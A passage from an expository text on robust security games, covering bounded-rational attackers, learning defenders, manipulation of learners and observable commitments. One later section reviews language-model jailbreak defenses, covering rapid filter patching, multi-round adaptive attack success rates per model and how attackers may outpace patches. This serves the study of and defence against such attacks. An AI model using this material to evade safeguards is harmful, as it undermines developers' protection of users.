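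One way to model an opponent's aims is to put them in the uncertainty set. *Adversaries With Incentives* (Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld, 2024) does this for image classifiers. The opponent can make any small change to a picture but gains only from certain mistakes. Someone who wants to disrupt traffic, for instance, gains more if a car reads a stop sign as a yield sign than if it confuses two signs that forbid similar turns. The developer lists the aims the opponent might have and trains the classifier against the worst one. This is the same as adversarial training if the list contains every possible aim, and the same as ordinary training if the list is empty.

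They measured how much accuracy a developer loses by assuming the opponent has the most hostile aim when the actual aim is milder. On the CIFAR-10 images, an adversarially trained classifier got 45.5 percent right against an opponent who gained from any mistake. It got 58.5 percent on average if only three wrong answers per class were useful to the opponent, 69.9 percent if only one was, and 79.8 percent if nobody attacked. An ordinary classifier got 93.1 percent without attacks, 13.3 points more than the adversarially trained one.

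Ehrenberg and colleagues report that models trained against a suitable list of aims did much better against opponents with those aims than adversarially trained models did, and were generally more accurate on unaltered pictures. The risk is that the list leaves out the opponent's real aim. They found this risk manageable in their tests, where they chose the opponents themselves. A longer list reduces the risk but lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures.

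## Attackers who do not respond perfectly

A defender who commits to a Stackelberg strategy assumes that she knows the attacker's payoffs exactly and that he will find his best action. Both assumptions are hard to justify when the attacker is a person. Korzhyk and colleagues acknowledge that a defender generally doesn't know these payoffs exactly and that the attacker may not respond optimally. He may also misjudge how often the guards are at each target.

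Small mistakes by the attacker can hurt the defender badly because her best commitment often leaves him indifferent between several actions. In the three-target game, for example, equal coverage gives the defender 1 if the attacker breaks the tie in her favor, but it can give her as little as 1/3 if he doesn't. According to *Pure or Unstable* (2026), in almost all games where the leader's best commitment is a random mix, a follower who gives up a very small amount of his own payoff can leave her with much less than she expected. A best commitment to one fixed action doesn't have this weakness, but security games usually call for random patrols.

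### Eight doors and three pirates

In *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games*, Pita, Jain and colleagues (2010) tested how people respond to such plans. Their 218 volunteers played 2,960 games of the kind used in ARMOR's evaluation. Three pirates guarded eight doors, representing the eight terminals at Los Angeles airport, and the player chose one door to rob. The players in the main experiment were engineering students. They started with $8, won or lost 15 cents per point, and earned $13.09 on average.

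Players knew what each door was worth to them and to the pirates. Before choosing, they saw either 0, 5 or 20 of the pirates' placements or the exact probability of a guard at each door. The pirates followed ARMOR's method, the robust plan, a plan with equal probabilities, or one of three versions of a new method called COBRA.

The simplest version of COBRA allows for imprecise choices. It prepares for the worst door among those worth nearly as much to the player as the best one, within 2.5 points on a scale from −10 to 10. This usually covered three or four doors. The other two versions also allow for anchoring, a tendency to assume that all options are equally likely until there is good evidence otherwise. They suppose that the player perceives each probability as

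α · (equal share) + (1 − α) · (true probability)

One version lowers α as the player sees more of the pirates' placements, and the other keeps it fixed.

The plans differed most in the game where small mistakes by the player could hurt the pirates most. The table shows each plan's assumed payoff and how many players who knew the exact probabilities chose a door at least that good for the pirates.

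| Plan | Payoff the pirates counted on | Players who chose such a door |
|---|---|---|
| ARMOR's method | 0.39 | 12.5% |
| COBRA, imprecise choices only | −0.36 | 70% |
| COBRA, fixed anchoring as well | −0.30 | 95% |
| Robust plan | −1.63 | 100% |

ARMOR's method relied on a choice that seven out of eight players didn't make. It earned the pirates an average of −2.19, less than the robust plan, while COBRA with fixed anchoring earned −0.33. That version of COBRA allowed for anchoring as well as imprecise choices, so the gap between the two averages doesn't isolate the benefit of allowing for imprecise choices. The simplest version of COBRA did beat ARMOR's method in the two games where mistakes were most harmful, at least when players had 20 observations or the exact probabilities.

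In a third game, where mistakes hurt the pirates less, ARMOR's method did significantly better than every other plan, including COBRA, when players knew the exact probabilities. Pita and colleagues later found a value of α that scored slightly better, −1.35 compared with −1.5, but they searched for it after seeing the first results. In the fourth game, which was zero-sum, any mistake by the attacker helps the defender, so ARMOR's method, the robust plan and the simplest version of COBRA are the same plan.

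The results on anchoring are also hard to explain. Players who know the exact probabilities shouldn't need to fall back on equal ones, yet in the first two games the plan designed for anchoring did better than the plan designed without it. Pita and colleagues suggest that people struggle to reason about complicated sets of probabilities. If so, the anchoring formula may have worked for a different reason than the one it was based on. The experiments are strong evidence that people don't optimize exactly, even with full information and money at stake, but weaker evidence for any particular model of what they do instead.

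### Drink-driving checkpoints in Rajasthan

In *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources*, Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2024) report a randomized field trial with the police in the Indian state of Rajasthan, which divided 223 police stations into three groups in 2010 and 2011. At 75 stations, the police held evening checkpoints at the one place that the local chief thought best for catching drunk drivers. At 72 stations, they moved the checkpoints at random among the three best places. The other 76 stations carried on as usual, with almost no checkpoints. If drivers didn't react to the police, the fixed checkpoints should have caught the most drunk drivers.

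Rotating checkpoints reduced accidents at night by 35 percent and deaths at night by 36 percent, over the campaign and the 90 days after it. The result for deaths is less certain, with a p-value just under 0.08. With fixed checkpoints, the reductions were about 8 and 22 percent, calculated from the paper's estimates, and neither was statistically significant. The difference between fixed and rotating checkpoints was significant for accidents but not for deaths. (The paper's abstract credits rotating checkpoints with reductions of 17 and 25 percent, but according to its main text these figures are for both kinds of checkpoint together.)

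Drivers reacted, though more slowly than a follower who knows the plan would. Police caught fewer drunk drivers at the fixed checkpoints as the weeks went by, while the number held steady at the rotating ones. After the campaign, Banerjee and colleagues also had the police at every station check the second-best road once. Stations with fixed checkpoints caught about 32 percent fewer drunk drivers there than stations without a campaign, even though a driver who knew about a fixed checkpoint on the best road could have switched safely to the second. This is probably because drivers who met the police on one road suspected they were on the other as well. The 32 percent estimate is imprecise because only 109 stations carried out the final check.

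Banerjee and colleagues then fitted a model of drivers' beliefs. Drivers in the model initially expect a crackdown to last about three days and think a checkpoint is more than twice as likely on the best road as on the third. With 20 checkpoints to allocate, the best campaign against these drivers lasts 100 days, puts only 40 percent of the checkpoints on the best road, and reduces drunk driving by 67 percent. If drivers knew the true odds, the best campaign would last 20 days, put 90 percent of the checkpoints on the best road, and reduce drunk driving by 97 percent. The best plan therefore depends on what people believe about the police as well as on what they want. These results come from simulations, and some of the estimates behind them are rough. For example, the estimate of how much a driver loses by meeting the police has a standard error almost as large as the estimate itself.

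### Three ways to repair the model

One repair is to predict the attacker's mistakes. In the quantal response model, he chooses better actions more often, but not always. The probability that he chooses action y is:

exp(λ · v(x, y)) / the sum over y′ of exp(λ · v(x, y′))

λ measures the attacker's precision. If λ is 0, he chooses at random, and as λ grows, he comes closer to always choosing his best response. The Coast Guard's PROTECT program uses this model to plan patrols, and Banerjee and colleagues used the same form to model how drivers choose between roads.

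Suppose the defender in the three-target game covers targets 1, 2 and 3 for 35, 35 and 30 percent of the time. An attacker who always chooses his best response hits target 3, and the defender gets 0.90. An attacker with a λ of 10 hits target 3 only 45 percent of the time and each of the others 27 percent, so the defender expects 0.69. An attacker with a λ of 100 hits target 3 almost 99 percent of the time.

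To use quantal response, a defender needs the attacker's payoffs and λ. She can estimate λ from past choices, but she may have few of these if attacks are rare. *Learning bounded rationality models of the adversary in repeated Stackelberg Security Games* notes that models fitted to past attacks ignore how attackers change their behavior after successes and failures. Quantal response also gives the defender's average result instead of a guaranteed one, so she may do much worse than 0.69 on a particular day.

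Another fix is to represent each of the attacker's payoffs as an interval instead of a single value. In Beck and colleagues' version, the leader commits first, the attacker's payoffs then take values within the intervals, and the attacker responds to both the commitment and those payoffs. The leader prepares for the values that lead to the response she likes least.

In the three-target game, an open target might be worth anywhere from 0.95 to 1.05 to the attacker, separately for each target. To be sure that he prefers target 3, the defender has to make it more attractive at a value of 0.95 than the other two are at 1.05. She therefore covers each of the first two targets just over 35.6 percent of the time, which leaves 28.8 percent for target 3, and can guarantee herself a payoff of about 0.86. She doesn't need to know how likely each of the attacker's possible payoffs is, but she still assumes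 that he optimizes exactly given the payoffs he has.

The defender can also list several types of attacker and estimate how likely each one is, as the company did with the thief and the arsonist. ARMOR's method does this too, but it slows down as the number of types grows. In tests by Pita and colleagues with ten doors and eight types, the method failed to finish within 20 minutes on average.

A list of types can lead to a different plan from intervals that contain the same payoffs. Suppose one attacker values three sites at 10, 6 and 0, and another values them at 0, 6 and 10. Neither would choose the middle site. But intervals that cover both attackers also include one who values the sites at 5, 6 and 5 and would choose the middle site. Beck and colleagues point out that adding in-between cases can change a leader's problem considerably, whereas it makes no such difference in ordinary robust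 optimization.

### Preparing for near-best responses

Instead of predicting how the attacker will go wrong, the defender can limit how far wrong he goes. The near-best-response set contains every action that gives him a payoff within ε of the best available:

U(x, ε) = all y in U with v(x, y) ≥ v(x, y′) − ε for every y′ in U

The defender then solves the robust problem with U(x, ε) as her uncertainty set.

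COBRA's allowance for imprecise choices works this way, with ε = 2.5. *Near-optimal robust bilevel optimization* (Besançon, Anjos and Brotcorne, 2019) studies the general problem and classifies it as robust optimization with a decision-dependent uncertainty set.

They give a small example in which the leader chooses x, which she wants to be as small as possible but which can't be below 0. The follower chooses y, which he wants to be as large as possible, up to 1 + x/10. The leader needs y to be at least 1 − x/10. If the follower optimizes exactly, she can choose x = 0, because he will choose y = 1. But if he may stop 0.1 short of his best, he could respond to x = 0 with y = 0.9, which is too low for her. She has to raise x to 0.5, where the lowest y he might choose is 0.95, exactly what she needs.

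The tolerance ε connects the two models. When it is 0, the set contains only best responses, and the defender is a pessimistic leader. When it is large enough, the set contains everything in U, and she is a robust defender. Pita and colleagues prove that any ε greater than twice the attacker's largest absolute payoff is large enough. A larger tolerance never improves the guarantee, because it can only add actions to the set.

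*Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (2023) points out that this approach doesn't depend on why the attacker departs from his predicted best action. The defender may be wrong about the attacker's payoffs, or he may have misread her plan or failed to work out the best reply. The drawback is that the approach may be more cautious than necessary when the defender knows the cause.

### The three-target game with a tolerance

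Korzhyk and colleagues did not consider imperfect attackers in their paper, so the following is a new calculation based on their three-target game. The attacker gets 1 − cᵢ from hitting target i, where cᵢ is the target's coverage. A target is therefore in the near-best-response set if its coverage is at most ε above the lowest coverage. The defender gets c₁, 2c₂ or 3c₃ if he hits target 1, 2 or 3, respectively. She can remove some targets from the set by covering them more, and then has to prepare only for attacks on the rest.

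If the defender leaves only target 3 in the set, with coverage m, the other two targets each need more than m + ε. Total coverage is 1, so 3m + 2ε < 1. The defender gets 3m, which can be as close as she likes to 1 − 2ε. If she left only target 1 or only target 2 in the set, she would get a third or two-thirds as much, respectively.

**Pushing out only target 1.** The defender now prepares for targets 2 and 3. To guarantee a payoff of V, she needs c₂ to be at least V/2 and c₃ to be at least V/3. Target 1 then needs more than V/3 + ε. Adding these up gives:

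V/2 + V/3 + V/3 + ε < 1

So she can bring V as close as she likes to 6(1 − ε)/7. V would be lower if she pushed out only target 2, which gives 3(1 − ε)/5, or only target 3, which gives (1 − ε)/2.

**Pushing out no target.** The defender prepares for all three targets, as in the robust plan, and gets 6/11.

She chooses whichever of these guarantees is highest. Since 1 − 2ε equals 6(1 − ε)/7 at ε = 1/8, and 6(1 − ε)/7 equals 6/11 at ε = 4/11, her guaranteed value is:

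- 1 − 2ε, if ε is at most 1/8
- 6(1 − ε)/7, if ε is between 1/8 and 4/11
- 6/11, if ε is at least 4/11

Below 4/11, this value is a supremum that she can approach as closely as she likes but can't reach, because a target whose payoff is exactly ε below the best still counts as a near-best response. She needs slightly more coverage to exclude it. The table ignores these tiny amounts. Its last column shows what happens if the attacker hits target 1 even though it is outside the tolerance.

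| Tolerance ε | Coverage of targets 1, 2 and 3 | Guarantee within the tolerance | Payoff if he hits target 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3%, 33.3%, 33.3% | 1 | 0.33 |
| 0.05 | 35%, 35%, 30% | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 0.125 | 37.5%, 37.5%, 25% | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| 0.3 | 50%, 30%, 20% | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 4/11 or more | 54.5%, 27.3%, 18.2% | 0.55 | 0.55 |

As ε rises, the defender moves gradually from the Stackelberg plan to the robust plan. At first she takes coverage from target 3 and divides it between the other two. Once ε passes 1/8, pushing target 2 out of the set would lose her more than it gains, so she also moves coverage from target 2 to target 1.

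In other games, a small increase in the tolerance can change the plan abruptly. If the guard is at the office, the thief from the first example gets 0 by staying at home and −1 by entering the warehouse. A company that has to choose a fixed post guards the office and expects no loss for any tolerance below 1. At a tolerance of 1, entering the warehouse becomes a near-best response, so the company moves the guard there and accepts a loss of 4.

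### Choosing the tolerance

A defender who can bound the error in her estimates of the attacker's payoffs can calculate ε from that bound. Suppose each estimate is within δ of the true payoff. She may underestimate the payoff of the attacker's best action by up to δ and overestimate that of another action by up to δ. His choice is therefore within 2δ of the best action by her estimates, so ε = 2δ covers every error of this size.

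The simple bound can be more cautious than necessary. If an open target is worth between 0.95 and 1.05 to the attacker, δ is at most 0.05, so ε is 0.1 and the guarantee is 0.80. The defender could guarantee 0.86 by working with the intervals directly, because an error in the value of an open target matters less when a guard is often there, which the simple bound ignores.

Errors of skill are harder to limit in advance. Pita and colleagues set the tolerance ε to 2.5 partly because it gave plans clearly different from both ARMOR's and the robust one, and they left a more precise method for later work. Data on past choices can help, but a tolerance that suits students in one game may not suit smugglers in another. The tolerance also depends on the units, so a defender who measures the attacker's payoffs in cents instead of dollars has to multiply ε by 100.

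The defender can also start from the result she needs. If she must average at least 0.7 in the three-target game, she can solve 6(1 − ε)/7 = 0.7 to find that the largest tolerance she can allow is about 0.18. Besançon and colleagues define a similar limit for problems with constraints, which is the largest tolerance at which the leader can still satisfy all of them. The defender still has to judge whether attackers' errors are likely to stay within the limit.

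### When the attacker wants something else

A tolerance is a natural way to allow for an attacker's limited skill, since an attacker who is trying to do well will usually avoid very bad choices. It is less suited to cases where the defender is wrong about the attacker's aim, because an attacker with a different aim may optimize perfectly and still make choices that look terrible by the payoffs the defender assumed.

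Suppose target 1 has a symbolic value the defender doesn't know about, so that hitting it when it is open is worth 2 to the attacker instead of 1. If she has planned for a moderate tolerance of 0.05, he hits target 1 and she gets 0.35 instead of the 0.90 she was counting on. The robust plan, which ignores his payoffs, would have given her 0.55.

A tolerance can, by luck, protect against an attacker with an unexpected aim. A company that plans for a tolerance of 1 guards the warehouse, which limits the damage an arsonist can do. But this works only because the company estimated that robbing the warehouse would leave the thief just 1 worse off than staying at home. If it had estimated 6, it would have needed a tolerance of 6 to guard against the same arsonist, even though he would do no more damage. The tolerance needed depends on the aim the company wrongly assumed, not on how dangerous the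 real one is.

A defender who is unsure about both the attacker's aim and his skill can combine the repairs. With COBRA, she can list several types of attacker, each with his own payoffs, and prepare for the near-best responses of each. An attacker whose aim is not on the list may still choose an action outside all of these response sets. She can rule that out by raising ε until the sets contain every action in U, but she then loses any benefit from knowing what most attackers want.

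## Attackers who learn and defenders who patch

In a Stackelberg game, the follower, here the attacker, sees the defender's plan and responds once. But someone attacking a language model can try again after seeing its answer, and the developer can change the safeguards in the meantime. Allowing for attacker mistakes doesn't capture this, because it treats a failed attack as an error and ignores what the attacker learns from it. Online learning, the study of repeated decisions with feedback, offers models of both the attacker and the developer.

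### Oblivious and adaptive adversaries

In online learning, a player makes a decision in each round and then suffers a loss. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) classifies adversaries by how many of the player's past decisions can affect the current loss. An oblivious adversary can be as hostile as he likes, but the loss in each round depends only on the player's decision in that round. A burglar who picks his targets for the whole year on January 1 is oblivious. An adaptive adversary can make the loss depend on every decision the player has made so far. An m-memory-bounded adversary reacts only to the current decision and the m before it.

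An adaptive adversary reacts to a series of decisions by the defender. It differs from an adaptive attack, which a tester can make against a filter that never changes.

Regret measures how much worse the player did than the best single decision, repeated in every round. If Lₜ is the loss in round t, ordinary regret is:

expected sum over t of Lₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) − min over x of the expected sum over t of Lₜ(x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, x)

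The second part changes the decision in each round but keeps all the earlier decisions the same. This is harmless with an oblivious adversary, because earlier decisions don't affect the loss. With an adaptive adversary, it describes an impossible situation, in which the adversary reacts to the player's actual decisions while the player secretly makes different ones.

Suppose burglars come only if they saw an unguarded warehouse the night before, and each visit costs the company 10, wherever the guard is that night. The company keeps its guard at the office for 100 nights. It loses nothing on the first night and 990 over the other 99. Moving the guard on any one night would not have changed that night's loss, so the company's ordinary regret is zero. But the company would have lost nothing if it had kept the guard at the warehouse from the start.

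Arora and colleagues therefore define policy regret, which compares the player's loss with what would have happened if the player had made the same decision all along:

expected sum over t of Lₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) − min over x of the sum over t of Lₜ(x, …, x)

The company's policy regret is 990. Policy regret and ordinary regret are equal against an oblivious adversary. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) likewise finds no natural interpretation for ordinary regret when the adversary is adaptive.

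### Opponents with long and short memories

No method can keep policy regret low against every adaptive adversary with unlimited memory. To prove this, Arora and colleagues pick a decision that the player makes in the first round with some positive probability p. The player loses nothing in the first round. If the player made that decision, they lose 1 in every later round whatever they do, and otherwise they lose nothing. Over T rounds, the player's expected loss is p(T − 1). Repeating a different decision from the start would have led to no loss, so policy regret grows in proportion to T. A burglar who copies a company's keys on the one night they are left out is this kind of adversary, if the company can't change its locks.

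If the adversary's memory is limited, the player can do better by changing decisions less often. Arora and colleagues start with any algorithm whose ordinary regret over J rounds is at most R(J). They make it keep each decision for τ rounds, where τ is larger than m, and learn only from the average loss over those rounds. Its policy regret is then at most:

τ · R(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ

The first term is the original algorithm's regret over T/τ decisions, each of which now counts τ times. The second accounts for the m rounds after each change of decision, when the adversary may still be reacting to the previous one. The third covers any rounds left over at the end. For a standard algorithm that chooses among a few options, R grows with the square root of the number of rounds. The best τ then grows as T^(1/3) and the bound as T^(2/3), so the policy regret per round approaches zero.

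But the bound approaches zero slowly. For two guard posts and an attacker who remembers one night, the formula gives a bound of about 43 percent of the largest possible nightly loss after 1,000 nights, and about 4 percent after a million. This is of little use to a company that posts one guard a night. An online service that faces thousands of attacks a day could benefit more, provided that its attackers forget, which is unlikely if they keep records or share what works.

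### Learning a commitment from observed attacks

A defender who doesn't know the attacker's payoffs can try different commitments and watch how he responds. In Conitzer's game of up and down, the leader would find that the follower goes right if she always plays down and left if she always plays up. She can then keep testing the midpoint between the last mix that sent him right and the last that sent him left. Ten tests locate his switching point to within a thousandth, enough to guarantee her 2.499 of the possible 2.5.

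Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala (2009), in *Learning and Approximating the Optimal Strategy to Commit To*, extend this search to larger games. The leader first tries random mixes until she has seen each response. She then searches between mixes that led to different responses, to find the boundaries where the follower switches. Once she knows the boundaries, she can find the best commitment with the same linear programs as if she knew his payoffs. If she has d actions and the follower has k, the number of rounds she needs is of the order of:

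Fk log k + dk²L

L is the precision required, and the method looks only for responses that occur for at least a share 1/F of all possible mixes.

In a security game, d can be enormous. There are 17 trillion ways to place ten guards at 100 targets, for example. *Learning Optimal Commitment to Overcome Insecurity* (Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia, 2014) gives a method whose number of rounds grows only polynomially with the size of the game's compact description. It deals with a single unknown set of payoffs, as does the method of Letchford and colleagues, who also assume that the follower ignores the future or that a new follower arrives each round. Under either assumption, followers have no reason to mislead the leader.

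Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2015), in *Commitment Without Regrets*, let the attacker change from round to round. An adversary picks each attacker from a list of k types whose payoffs the defender knows. They compare the defender's results with those of the best fixed commitment, taking into account how each attacker would have responded to it. With n targets and T rounds, the regret is at most of these orders:

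- √(T · n²k log(nk)), if the defender learns each attacker's type after the attack
- T^(2/3) · nk · log^(1/3)(nk), if she sees only which target he hit

In both cases the average regret goes to zero, but the defender needs many attacks to learn from. With eight targets, five attacker types and payoffs between −1 and 1, the first bound falls to 0.1 per round after about 118,000 attacks, ignoring the constant factor.

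Balcan and colleagues also prove that the defender needs some restriction on the types. In their example, she loses 1 if the attacker hits either of two outer targets and nothing if he hits the middle one. Each attacker hits the middle target only if her odds for the guard fall within a range. Each new attacker's range is a randomly chosen half of the previous attacker's, so she guesses the wrong half about half the time. Yet odds within the last attacker's range would have sent every attacker to the middle target. Her regret is therefore at least T/2, even if she learns each type after the attack.

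Their second bound holds only if the adversary fixes the sequence of attackers in advance. The first also holds if the adversary picks each attacker after seeing the defender's earlier plans. But regret then has the flaw that Arora and colleagues identified, because a different plan might have led the adversary to pick different attackers.

### Misleading a defender who learns

A patient attacker can give false answers to a defender's tests. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with one guard and two targets. The defender loses 1 if the attacker hits an open target and nothing if he hits a covered one. When open, target A is worth 3 to the attacker and target B is worth 1. A covered target is worth nothing to him. A defender who knows these values covers A three-quarters of the time and B the rest, which makes each target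 worth an average of 3/4 to the attacker. If he breaks the tie in her favor, he hits A, and she expects to lose 1/4.

Now suppose that while the defender is learning, the attacker acts as if A were worth only 1. She then divides the guard's time equally. He hits A and gets 3/2, while her expected loss rises to 1/2. His choice doesn't reveal the deception, because an attacker who really valued A at 1 would be as willing to hit A as the other target.

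Equal coverage is also the robust plan in this game. Gan and colleagues prove that when each guard can cover any single target, the attacker can always do best by getting the defender to learn a robust plan, which she could have computed without watching him. They leave out what he loses by pretending while she learns, and they assume that he keeps pretending afterward.

The defender can make the pretense unprofitable. If she reduces coverage of B to 49 percent whenever she learns that equal coverage is best, an attacker who keeps pretending has to hit B. He gets 0.51 there, less than the 0.75 he would get by being honest. Gan and colleagues give a method for computing such policies, which did significantly better than ignoring manipulation in randomly generated games.

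Another remedy is for the defender to react slowly. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, assume that the attacker values a payoff one round later at γ times its present worth, where γ is below 1. If the defender waits D rounds before using what she has seen, he gains from misleading her only after that delay. With payoffs between 0 and 1, the total gain is worth at most γ^D/(1 − γ) to him now. He therefore never gives up more than this amount to mislead her, so his choices stay within the near-best-response set with ε equal to that amount. If γ is 0.9, a delay of 50 rounds brings ε down to about 0.05. If γ is 0.99, the same ε requires a delay of more than 750 rounds, so a very patient attacker forces the defender to learn very slowly.

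An attacker can also exploit a learning defender without hiding his aims. According to *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019), a player facing a learner with vanishing ordinary regret can, under mild conditions, get almost as much per round as a Stackelberg leader. Suppose the attacker has the leader's payoffs in Conitzer's game and the defender has the follower's. If both choose at the same time, each gets 1. But if the attacker plays down slightly more than half the time, a learning defender will learn to play right. The attacker then gets almost 2.5 and the defender only about 0.5, although her regret is close to zero.

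In constant-sum games, where the two payoffs always add up to the same amount, the attacker can't get more than the Stackelberg value. The same limit holds if the defender has only two actions, or if her algorithm has no *swap regret*, meaning she couldn't have done much better by replacing one action with another in every round where she used it. Many common algorithms lack this property and favor whichever action has done best on average so far. In some games with three or more actions, an attacker can get more than the Stackelberg value from a defender who uses such an algorithm.

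Computing a near-best way to exploit these rules can be hard. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, prove that unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can come within some fixed amount per round of the best achievable payoff in every game. In zero-sum games, however, an attacker who best-responds in each round comes within the learner's regret bound of the optimum. The hardness result gives defenders little protection, because an attacker can profit from a simple trick, like the one in the two-target game, without finding the best strategy.

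### Patching language models

Developers of language models learn from attacks too. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Rapid Response* that developers watch for new jailbreaks and block each kind soon after it appears, instead of relying on a single defense to resist every attack. They pointed out that attackers had publicly broken even strong defenses within hours of release.

Peng and colleagues tested six jailbreaking strategies on three models, each with a filter that checks users' inputs. They gave the defense one or a few successful examples of each strategy, and another language model then wrote up to 1,000 similar attacks per strategy. The generated attacks in effect form an uncertainty set around an observed attack. Of the five ways they compared of using these attacks, retraining the filter worked best. With a single example of each strategy, retraining cut the success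 rate of new attacks of the same kind by 99.6 percent on average, and that of unseen variants by 93.6 percent. The retrained filter refused only slightly more ordinary requests.

Much of the improvement came from the generated attacks. When retrained on one example per strategy and no generated attacks, the filter let through 12 percent of attacks, familiar kinds and variants combined. When retrained on the full set, it let through about 1.3 percent. Rules that match text patterns also worked well against the familiar kinds but did noticeably worse against variants.

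These results show that a filter can generalize from very few examples. They are weaker evidence about attackers who react, because the researchers chose the variants in advance. In online learning terms, they tested the patches against an oblivious adversary. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know how the patching works may be able to design attacks around it. They also assume that the developer can recognize a successful jailbreak afterward, which may be difficult if attackers rarely use it.

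Rapid patching is the opposite of the delay that Haghtalab and colleagues recommend. Their defender waits because she needs honest evidence of the attacker's aims. A developer who has found a working jailbreak can block it without knowing anyone's aims, and attackers can keep using it until he does. But fast patching gives an attacker a reason to save his best jailbreak for when it is most valuable to him.

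### When the attacker can return

The risk implied by a 1.3 percent success rate depends on how attempts are related. If every attempt has an independent 1.3 percent chance of success, an attacker who makes 53 attempts is more likely than not to succeed at least once. If instead 1.3 percent of attacks always work and the rest never do, repeating a failed attack is useless, but an attacker who finds one that works can reuse it until the developer blocks it. An attacker who learns from each refusal may do better than in either case.

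*Adaptive Adversaries*, by Jain, Hartmann and Li, measures what happens when the attacker keeps trying and the defender stays the same. Language models attacked other models in 21 scenarios for AI agents. The attacker saw the defender's earlier replies and could change its approach for up to 15 rounds, while the defender treated each round as a new conversation. Attacks succeeded in 0 to 1 percent of cases in the first round, and in 8.3 to 19.0 percent over all 15 rounds. Repetition alone may explain much of this increase, since 15 independent attempts with a 1 percent chance each would succeed at least once 14 percent of the time.

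The averages also hide large differences. Claude Opus 4.6 had an overall attack success rate of 8.3 percent, but in one scenario the rate was 60 percent, compared with 7 percent for GPT-5.4. The 60 percent figure is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 36 to 80 percent, but an attacker who can choose where to return will prefer that scenario, so the average understates the risk from such an attacker. Pooling the successes of three attacking models also yielded up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best single attacker found, so a test with one attacker can miss many attacks that would work.

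A developer who replays old attacks on a patched model changes the defense but holds the attackers' behavior fixed, as ordinary regret does. To estimate policy regret, a tester would have to let attackers respond to each version of the safeguards over the whole period.

Suppose that attackers need nine days on average to find a new jailbreak after each patch, and that the developer needs one day to notice and block it. Attackers then have a working jailbreak on 10 percent of days. If the developer also needs nine days, that share rises to 50 percent. A test run just after a patch could show a success rate near zero in both cases. To tell them apart, the developer has to measure how long attackers take to find a new jailbreak and how long each one stays usable.

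How much harm attackers do in that time depends on what they want from the model. Peng and colleagues expect patching to work better when each failure does little damage, or when an attacker needs a long series of answers and the developer can interrupt it. If a single answer can cause serious harm, blocking the jailbreak a day later doesn't undo that harm.

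## What a defender gains or loses by being observed

In leader-follower models, a defender gains when the attacker can see her plan. In Conitzer's game, the leader gets up to 2.5 if the follower knows the probabilities with which she chooses her actions, but only 1 if they choose at the same time. *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2004) shows that in almost all finite games, a leader whose follower knows these probabilities does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium. In practice, though, police forces use unmarked cars and plain-clothes officers, and few companies publish their guards' rosters.

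Both practices can make sense, because attackers might observe different things. An attacker might learn the odds with which the defender picks each action, the action she has drawn, or how many guards she has. He might also learn these things unreliably or not at all.

### A commitment that may go unseen

Suppose the leader in Conitzer's game commits to even odds, and the follower sees this with probability q. If he sees it, he goes right, breaking the tie in her favor, and she gets 2.5. If he doesn't, he expects her to play up, as in the Nash equilibrium, so he goes left and she gets 0.5. By a new calculation from the game's payoffs, she expects:

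2.5q + 0.5(1 − q) = 0.5 + 2q

If she always plays up, she gets 1 whether or not he is watching. Committing to even odds is therefore better only if q is above 1/4.

This threshold doesn't depend on what the follower expects when he can't see the leader's odds. Whichever action she takes, she gets 2 more if he goes right than if he goes left, so the choice he makes without seeing her odds changes the payoff from both of her plans by the same amount. His expectations do affect how much she gets. If q is above 1/4 and he works out that she will choose even odds, he is indifferent between left and right even when he can't see them. He may then go right, which gives her the full 2.5.

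### Observation with errors

In *Commitment and observability in games*, Bagwell (1995) studied a follower who always receives a signal of the leader's move, though the signal is sometimes wrong. He found that even slight noise in the signal eliminates the leader's advantage.

Conitzer's game illustrates his argument. Without noise, a leader who commits to down gets 2, because the follower sees this and goes right. Now suppose the follower gets a signal of her action that is wrong with probability ε. If he is sure that she plays down, he treats a signal of "up" as an error and still goes right. But then she can play up and get 3, so "down, right" is no longer an equilibrium. The only equilibrium in fixed actions is "up, left", which gives her 1, even if the signal is wrong only one time in a million.

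Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that this result depends on excluding mixed strategies, because Bagwell's game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the Stackelberg one when the noise is small. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, had reached a similar conclusion for almost all games with any number of players. They showed that at least one of the outcomes possible without noise is still approximately an equilibrium outcome when there is a little noise.

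Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, worked out the mixed equilibria of a game that is Conitzer's in different units. The leader's payoffs differ only in scale, and the follower's best replies are the same. In the equilibrium close to Stackelberg's, the leader plays down with probability 1 − ε and up with probability ε. The follower goes right if the signal is "down". If it is "up", she is as likely to have played up as the signal is to be wrong, so he is indifferent. He then goes right with probability:

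(1 − 4ε)/(2 − 4ε)

Because the leader sometimes plays up, the follower has a reason to pay attention to the signal. In Conitzer's payoffs, the leader gets about 1.99 with 1 percent noise and 1.875 with 10 percent, compared with 2 without noise.

However, there is also a mixed equilibrium close to "up, left", so we can't tell from theory alone what players will do. Huck and Müller tested this with 120 economics students, divided equally among versions with no noise, 1 percent noise and 10 percent noise. Each version had 20 leaders, who played five rounds against different followers.

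| Leaders who committed, out of 20 | First round | Fifth round |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 15 | 14 |
| 1 percent noise | 13 | 19 |
| 10 percent noise | 7 | 14 |

With noise, more leaders committed as they gained experience, the opposite of what Bagwell's result would suggest. At 10 percent noise, though, most leaders didn't commit at first, so a defender who faces a new attacker each time may not get the benefit that experienced players get. The groups were also small, and the result without noise was odd. Commitment should have been most attractive there, but it didn't increase, and Huck and Müller suspect that the students got bored.

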